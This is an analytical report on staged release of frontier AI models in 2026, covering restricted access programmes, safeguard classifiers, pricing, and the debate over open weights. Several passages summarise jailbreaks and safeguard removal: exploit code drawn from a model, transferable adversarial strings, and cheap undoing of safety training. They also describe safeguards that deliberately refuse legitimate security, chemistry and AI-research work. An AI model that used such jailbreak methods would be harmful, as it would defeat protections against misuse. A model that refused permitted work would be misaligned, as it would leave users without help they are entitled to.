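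Carbon followed the same path as Argon. Its first users were cybersecurity companies, as Moon (2026) noted in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. On November 10, Google opened it to the same four groups as Argon, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Three of the year's restricted releases, one from OpenAI and two from Google, therefore lasted 13 days. The match may be a coincidence, since a government decision ended OpenAI's restricted release and Google ended its own two.

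These waits were short compared with those in earlier staged releases. OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2 and nearly 18 months to drop the waiting list for GPT-3. However, the 2026 figures leave out any time before the announcement. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking ability might reach the most serious level in its safety framework. Counting from September 3 excludes that delay and the weeks in which OpenAI's staff already had the model.

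Twice in 2026, ordinary customers couldn't use the highest-ranked model on the Intelligence Index. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first with 60 points on an earlier version of the index, but US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend it. The best model anyone could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. The second was Carbon, which led the index from October 28 while only selected companies had access. Mythos Preview may have been a third in the spring. For most of the rest of the year, paying customers could use the top-ranked model.

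Companies don't restrict every new model at first. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers on the day it announced the model (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), even though it outscored September's GPT-6 Astra by five points. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.2. Once a company trusts its safeguards for one model, it can apply them to the next without another waiting period.

### How the public versions differ

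Google first gave Argon to security teams in its Fairwind Program, without the usual safeguards (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The version it later opened to everyone refuses requests that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The 13 days in the table are therefore the wait for this restricted version, and most customers still lack the abilities that made Google cautious.

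This division is clearest at Anthropic, which sells the two versions under different names, Fable and Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

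Most customers rarely encounter the fallback. Anthropic reported that it occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, and Artificial Analysis saw it on 2% of tasks in a test of professional work. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. These averages are a poor guide for a biologist or a security engineer, whose ordinary work falls in the subjects Anthropic restricts.

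The difference is largest in those subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5.2 on this test. When the safeguards flag a Fable customer's request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was the strongest model on the market in mid-June and has its own safeguards.

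Classifiers also block harmless work. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier that could produce false positives (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards and said they then blocked substantially fewer legitimate requests. Teams whose work is still blocked can apply to the verification programmes for adjusted safeguards.

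GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI reserved the most powerful of these capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. For everyone else, it trained the model to respect security boundaries and added automated checks that block harmful answers.

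### Plans, usage limits and prices

When a company announces general access to a model, it may mean access for paying customers. On the day that Kavukcuoglu announced general access to Argon, Google offered it in the Gemini app to subscribers on the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Among consumers, only Ultra subscribers can use Carbon, according to a December post by Google reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*. Pro subscribers can use Neon, and people who pay nothing get Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday tasks.

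This order doesn't exactly match the models' abilities. Neon, which Google includes in its cheaper plan, scores slightly higher on the Intelligence Index than Carbon, which Google reserves for Ultra. Neon also costs about 17% less per task. Running costs probably influence Google's choice of plan for each model at least as much as concern about misuse does.

Anthropic's difficulties with Fable 5 in July show how much a shortage of computing power can restrict access. The model returned on July 1 with a cap on use, and Anthropic announced that subscribers would have to pay for it separately from July 8. It then postponed that change several times. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) describes the lasting arrangement Anthropic settled on July 20. Subscribers to the expensive Max and Team Premium plans got Fable 5 at about half the normal usage limits. Those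 on the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits, after receiving an initial $100 worth. Anthropic attributed the changes to unexpectedly high demand.

Fable 5.2 is available on much the same terms. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, Anthropic's German help page on the launch offers, Pro subscribers could use Fable models within their plan for one week, for up to half of their weekly allowance. After that they use credits again. Max and Ultra subscribers have continuing access and received one to three extra refills of their Fable allowance, depending on how long they had been paying. The free plan includes no Fable model.

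Developers who use an API pay by the token. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra now costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Both models are 20% cheaper than their predecessors. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much, at $2 and $10. Google's Argon costs the same as Sol, according to the engineer Aleksei Aleinikov in *Gemini 4 Argon on Vertex AI* (2026).

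A short question costs a few cents at any of these prices, but a long task can cost much more, because a model working as an agent may read and write millions of tokens. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put the average cost of a task on its index at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point less. Someone who set 20 such tasks a day would pay about $65 a day with Astra and $14 with GPT-6.1 Sol. By November 17, a customer who had waited 11 weeks could get GPT-6 Astra's score from GPT-6.2 Sol at about 15% of the cost per task.

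Location, data retention and default settings also limit access. None of the three leading companies offers its own service in mainland China or Russia. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to Fable and Mythos for 30 days to check for misuse, which may prevent organisations with strict confidentiality rules from using the models. It exempts eligible customers for now and is preparing a system that monitors data on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI switched Astra off by default for large businesses, so their employees could use it only after an administrator enabled it.

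### What three users could get on December 3, 2026

Three people might want to check the same old web program for security flaws on December 3, 2026: a student who pays nothing, a freelance programmer with a Claude Pro subscription, and an employee of a security firm that has passed Anthropic's checks.

The student can open the Gemini app and have Gemini 4 Hydrogen explain the code and suggest repairs. But the student can't select Neon or Carbon, and Claude's free plan doesn't include Fable. The student could also download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, though running a large one requires expensive hardware.

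The freelancer can use Fable 5.2 by buying credits, since the included week has ended. Fable can restructure the program, write tests for it and work on it for hours. If the freelancer asks for a working attack to prove a flaw is real, Fable's safeguards may flag the request and pass it to Opus 4.8, which may also refuse. A Google AI Pro subscription would add Neon, and AI Ultra would add Carbon, but both models have safeguards against such requests.

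The security firm can give the whole job to Mythos 5.2, including the attack. If the work takes two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, the firm would pay $16 for the input and $8 for the output, or $24 in all. Fable 5.2 would cost the freelancer the same through the API, because Anthropic charges the same price for both versions. The freelancer can afford Mythos but can't buy it without passing Anthropic's verification programme, which is open to organisations.

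## The case for limited release first and wider release later

Anthropic lets some vetted security firms use Claude Mythos 5.2 to write working attacks on programs. It tries to stop other customers from doing the same with Fable 5.2, which is the same model at the same price. People who favour limited release defend this unequal treatment as temporary. They argue that some abilities are too dangerous to give everyone at once, that a developer can't take back weights it has published, and that a delay gives defenders time to prepare. These reasons are consistent with wanting nearly everyone to have the model eventually.

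### Why supporters want access to widen slowly

The argument starts with abilities that are useful for both attack and defence. Finding a flaw in software is the first step both to repairing it and to exploiting it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash an OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the developers, who fixed the flaw. If Anthropic had trained the model to be bad at finding flaws, defenders would have lost that ability too.

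If a model has an ability that can be used for attacks, a developer that wants to keep the ability but prevent the attacks has to control who uses it and how. Shevlane's *Structured access* aims for this control, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued in detail against publishing the weights of some future models. They were concerned with models that match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks, and with extreme harms such as new biological weapons or attacks on vital infrastructure. Safeguards on published models are easy to remove. Anyone could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the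 safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Safety tests of an original model therefore reveal little about altered copies.

Publishing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. An attacker doesn't need much money either. Seger and colleagues estimated that answering a 750-word prompt with the largest Llama 2 model cost no more than six cents. A single serious flaw might be enough to disrupt a power grid or a bank.

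Openness has usually helped defenders of ordinary software, so Seger and colleagues explained why AI models might be different. They drew on work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which compares how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers can often find a software flaw without anyone publishing it, while a patch usually fixes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Faults in a language model are harder to trace, and retraining often fixes them only in part. Nobody can make users install the corrected version, and malicious users have good reason to keep the faulty one. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders varies with the model and its use.

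They recommended against publishing the weights of the riskiest models "at least initially", and expected that some might become safe to publish as society's defences improved. They did not claim that any model of 2023 was already too dangerous to publish. They cited GPT-4 and Claude 2, which customers used through an API, as examples of the safer alternative. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also restricted API access, because a customer with a good enough jailbreak could get dangerous help without the weights.

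The companies do not expect these abilities to stay scarce for long. In a draft announcement accidentally made public in March, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, called early access an "adaptation window" in which trusted defenders can strengthen their systems.

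A head start is especially useful in software because repairs last. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, an attacker who later gets an equally good model can't exploit it. The argument is weaker for biology, because no one can protect the public against a new pathogen overnight. Even in software, defenders gain little from a few months' lead if they don't fix the flaws they find. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, reporting and patching the flaws its model found.

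### How OpenAI's "critical" rating changed a release

Companies that restrict models need a way to decide which ones to restrict. Many use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that a company defines in advance and that require stronger precautions once a model reaches them. OpenAI published its first set in December 2023, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Under this policy, a model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

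- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks from them, at all levels of severity and without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Its earlier models had reached only "high", the level below. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI isolated testing environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of danger.

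Further tests supported the higher rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of a well-protected operating system.

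On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating. Under that rating, OpenAI could release Astra only after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen those safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch attempts that get past the model's refusals. It also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

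Paying customers could use Astra by the following week, without its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Under this kind of threshold, OpenAI could sell a model it had rated critical as soon as it judged the safeguards good enough, so release depended as much on its assessment of the safeguards as on its assessment of the danger.

### How Anthropic sells one model as two products

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so Anthropic has to separate them with safeguards, including the classifiers that trigger Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable when it did mainly because it had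 greater confidence in the safeguards.

It is hard to decide where a classifier should start blocking requests. Correcting the layout of a web page is clearly harmless and building a chain of attacks is clearly dangerous, but a request to find security flaws could come from either a defender or an attacker. A classifier set to block only ambiguous and dangerous requests would mistakenly let some dangerous ones through, so Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra zone a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

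The margin also reduces what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow kind of answer, and with a wide margin that answer is often a harmless one that the classifier had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor. It considers a jailbreak more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful ability, and most serious if it is "universal", meaning one prompt unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30, although Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks.

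In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them, which prompted the US government to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It classed the jailbreak as minor but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. By Anthropic's own account, the classifier blocks something people could easily get elsewhere and interrupts programmers more often during routine coding and debugging.

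Anthropic says part of the problem is that there is no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, which measures marginal risk.

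### Who gets into the restricted programmes

Anthropic chose the organisations that first took part in Project Glasswing. They included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, with up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic. In exchange, they agreed to share with one another what they learned, as far as they could.

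In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, looking for ones whose software could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

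On October 6, Anthropic opened a formal application process for Mythos by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only weaker models. Existing Glasswing members move to the program's highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also allows individuals to apply for the lowest tier. A freelance programmer with a Claude Pro subscription could therefore use Mythos 5.2 to check whether a suspected flaw is real, but not to develop attack tools.

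OpenAI's programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks, according to The Stack. The extra abilities are off by default, so an approved customer has to enable them for particular users or projects.

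Google launched its Fairwind Program on September 2 with more than 650 partners. It gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and telephone networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct.

| Programme | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
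|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity or business verification; secure sign-in |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations; up to 75 users each | Authorised test attacks and development of attack tools | Evidence of professional security work; background checks; controlled devices |
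| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations; up to 25 users each | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | As for Red Team Access, plus detailed review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, but not on Astra | Identity verification; individuals also need a physical security key |
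| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on Astra; some specialised cybersecurity models | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments and other organisations | Cybersecurity versions of Gemini for defence and research | Checks on the organisation's history; secure sign-in |

Vetting can't guarantee that an approved user will behave well, so the companies also monitor use. Anthropic keeps most participants' data for this purpose, as it does with other Fable customers. OpenAI monitors how people use Daybreak and limits them to authorised work, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*. Google requires its partners to track which employees use the models and how.

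All three companies forbid participants to resell access. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Mythos on a customer's behalf, but only for services it has specifically approved. It bars even its most trusted users from using the models for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

### Who checks the companies' claims of danger

A company that restricts a model usually decides for itself how dangerous the model is, which safeguards are good enough, and who may use the unrestricted version. Toh and Jain object that this arrangement is fast but lacks independent verification. For instance, OpenAI's definition of "critical" leaves room for judgement because one route to the rating requires a model to defeat "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI published examples from browser software and an operating system but did not explain how many systems would have been enough.

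Anthropic's account of its safeguards changed quickly. On June 2, it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that to its knowledge no other company had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for at least a month, so the June 2 statement may have been cautious, but outsiders could not easily tell what standard the safeguards had met during that week.

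The companies' choices also affect competition among their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that access to models had become a source of advantage, alongside talent and data. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without access has to compete with others that have it, however good its staff are.

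Outsiders can check some of the claims about what these models can do. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux kernel fixed flaws that Anthropic reported to them, including one in a line of FFmpeg code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. For many flaws that still needed fixing, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of digital fingerprint that people can later use to confirm that Anthropic had those exact details in April. Google has fixed at least one of two V8 flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber reportedly found. These repairs are good evidence that the models can find serious flaws, but they don't settle whether the public should have to wait for access to the models.

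Government bodies and other outside testers also examine the safeguards. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on independent testing for cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposes giving researchers the minimum access their work requires, so that outsiders can study a restricted model without spreading its dangerous abilities.

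Many supporters of limited release agree that companies should not have the final say. Seger and colleagues recommended outside evaluation and government enforcement, and Toh and Jain want an independent body to decide which models require restrictions. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent organisation might be best placed to run large projects like Glasswing. These proposals would change who decides, but dangerous abilities would still be released slowly.

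Supporters can also reply that a company that withholds a harmless model can release it a month later, but one that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can never withdraw them. This is a strong reason for caution about releasing weights. It is a weaker reason to restrict an API, because a company can close an API within hours, although that doesn't undo attacks customers have already carried out. Restrictions on API access therefore need better evidence of danger, or a real prospect of ending soon.

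### What safeguards cost honest users

Companies that set wide safety margins knowingly refuse some legitimate work. Penn told Axios that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that its safeguards might redirect some legitimate security work to the weaker model. The restrictions extended beyond hacking and biology. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 also declined requests related to chemistry and distillation, and gave worse answers to questions about building advanced AI. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

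Anthropic's main reply is that customers would otherwise have had to wait longer for the whole model. Penn acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might initially block harmless requests, but said Anthropic wanted to make Fable available safely as soon as it could. For someone who uses Fable to write ordinary software or analyse contracts, a model with some unnecessary refusals is probably better than no model, though a security researcher benefits much less.

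Verification is supposed to keep legitimate security researchers from being blocked. AppSec Santa (2026) published an account by a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. At the time, the programme covered only weaker models. The researcher's request hadn't changed, but Anthropic now knew who was making it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

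Small firms and people who work alone have a harder time getting access. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and show evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access, and OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red. Both companies also warn that their safeguards may block permitted work even after approval.

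Access has also widened more slowly than OpenAI planned. On September 1, OpenAI expected to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. After GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November, Blue members still had only the standard version of both Astra models, and OpenAI was working on reducing refusals for them too.

Companies can help more people by sharing a model's results instead of the model. Seger and colleagues gave the example of a system that could discover both medicines and poisons. A few trusted people could run it, and everyone could still have the medicines. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) applied a similar idea to software. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but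 they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on similar terms. The arrangement is safest when customers scan only their own code, because a list of unrepaired flaws in someone else's program can help an attacker even without instructions for exploiting them.

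## The case for wide release, including open weights

A business that has Claude Mythos scan its code depends on Anthropic to decide whether it qualifies, what the scan covers and how long the service lasts. Supporters of wide release object to this dependence. They think that a few companies have too much control over who uses the most capable models and that outsiders can't check those companies' decisions.

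The case for wide release often combines the claim that everyone should be able to use the best models, which a company can allow by selling access through an API, with the claim that everyone should be able to download the weights. A cheap API with no waiting list might satisfy someone who wants small firms to get the same help as large ones. People who fear losing access to that API, or who want to study the model's internals, need the weights.

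### Who decides how a model behaves

Solaiman's main argument for access concerns power. Large technology companies have the data, computing power and sales channels that a leading model requires, so they influence how models behave and what researchers work on. Most are in Western countries but sell worldwide, so they can impose their values on other cultures. Solaiman gives the example of sexual content, which is acceptable in some cultures and illegal in others. A company that opens a restricted model to selected users still chooses the users and sets the rules.

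*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed the argument for open weights in more detail. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta and EleutherAI, which had published open models. The paper identified five ways open-weight models differ from closed ones: more people can get them, users can change them more freely, users can run them on their own machines, the developer can't take them back, and the developer can't monitor their use. It traced both the benefits and the risks to these properties. For example, a user who can change a model can adapt it to a neglected language or remove its safeguards.

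Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people build when they don't need a company's permission. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These examples are good arguments for open AI in general, but they involve small, specialised models, so they don't show that anyone needs the weights of a frontier model.

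### Losing access to a supplier's model

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, concluded that even users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes.

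Nobody could have done this to people who already had the weights. Kapoor and colleagues' fourth property of open models is that a developer can't take them back. This is the main danger of open weights, but it also guarantees that honest users can keep the model.

Open weights also protect customers when companies retire old models or change their prices, as they regularly do. DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August 2026, according to Mozilla, but a customer using an open-weight model can take the same weights to another hosting company.

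An organisation that runs its own model usually has to use a weaker one. On September 1, the best model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small organisation can own a useful model, but it probably can't run the strongest open one itself.

Governments have similar concerns. RUSI expects American restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models and national projects, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, so it depends on a Chinese company for future versions, although Alibaba can't withdraw the weights it has already published.

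Publishing weights doesn't by itself give poorer countries a usable model. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, points out that an openly licensed model can remain out of reach because the data, computing and expertise are elsewhere. For people without these, a cheap API may be more useful than free weights.

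### Competition and the 2026 fight over a ban

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of copying an American model through distillation. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". The letter's 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face.

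The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. According to Fortune (2026), they argued that such software supports most of the internet and gave generations of American engineers a shared base to build on. Kapoor and colleagues expected open weights to help in the same way, because a start-up can build a product on an existing model instead of paying to train one. They estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices.

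Open weights do less for competition in chips and cloud computing, where Kapoor and colleagues thought they were unlikely to weaken the few dominant firms. They also noted that open developers don't usually see how people use their models, and so lack information that closed developers use to improve theirs.

Many supporters have a commercial interest in openness. None of the original signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) describes open release as a market strategy for large AI firms, although he thinks other companies can still learn from what they share. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first, but OpenAI joined an expanded list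 that Microsoft published, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still considering a ban in late August. Mozilla wrote in its September report that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Who is left out of limited releases

Anthropic gave places in Project Glasswing mainly to large companies and to organisations whose software many people depend on. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with limited places, but it leaves out local hospitals, small banks and most software firms, even those that badly need help.

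Organisations outside the programme had to lobby Anthropic for a place. The June expansion covered more than fifteen countries, so RUSI overstates the case when it argues that restrictions on national-security grounds leave out every country except the United States. The US government does have a privileged position, though, because under a June executive order companies can voluntarily let it examine certain models before any other partner. The threshold for choosing those models is classified, so outsiders can't tell which ones qualify.

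Small defenders have gained some options since the spring, such as Anthropic's code-scanning service and the lowest tier of its verification programme. But Anthropic and OpenAI still don't give a skilled tester working alone access to their models' full abilities.

Supporters of open weights want to remove the application process. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software could download a model, use it to check the code privately, and fix any flaws it found. Attackers could use the same model to look for flaws to exploit, so the argument depends on whether defenders or attackers would benefit more.

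### What outside researchers can study

A researcher with API access can send a model thousands of questions and study the answers. This is enough to test for bias or measure how often a jailbreak works, if the company allows it. To understand why the model gives a particular answer, however, researchers need to examine the calculations inside it, which they can't do through an API. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that several kinds of research on safety and security require the weights.

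Safeguards can also prevent legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce. The 2026 restrictions directly affected AI researchers, since Fable 5 gave worse answers to questions about building advanced AI. When a company retires a closed model, outside researchers can no longer repeat earlier experiments on it.

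The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models whose supporters include the head of Hugging Face, argues that the United States needs leading open models if it is to make fundamental advances in AI. A university can study an older open model, but the findings may not apply to a much stronger one.

Even with the weights, researchers can't answer every question. To find out whether a model learned a bias from its training text or exaggerated one that was already there, they have to compare the model with the text, which few developers publish. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

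Some specialists get more access than ordinary customers, but the terms are often unclear. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't know what kind of access a company has given them or how far they can test the model. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects stricter criteria, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

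Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Most companies published safety test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had been trained on the answers.

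| Company | Score out of 100 | Published its main model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes |
| xAI | 14 | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No |

The five open-weight developers averaged 50 points and the other eight about 35, but without IBM the open-weight average falls to about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were much more widely used than IBM's, all scored below the overall average. Publishing weights lets outsiders test a model but doesn't show them how the company made it. Someone who mainly wants companies to be more transparent could get much of that through disclosure rules, without open weights.

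### The marginal risk framework

Open models can help people do harm, but so can search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing tools already pose. They set out six steps for assessing a single kind of misuse and tried them on tools that find software flaws automatically.

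| Step | What to ask | Their answer for flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, small groups or governments could search software for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Measure the existing risk | How much danger is there without open models? | Attackers already had automated tools, and needed only one usable flaw |
| 3. List existing defences | What protects people now? | Defenders ran similar tools, used several layers of security and paid people who reported flaws |
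| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers using them successfully for this purpose |
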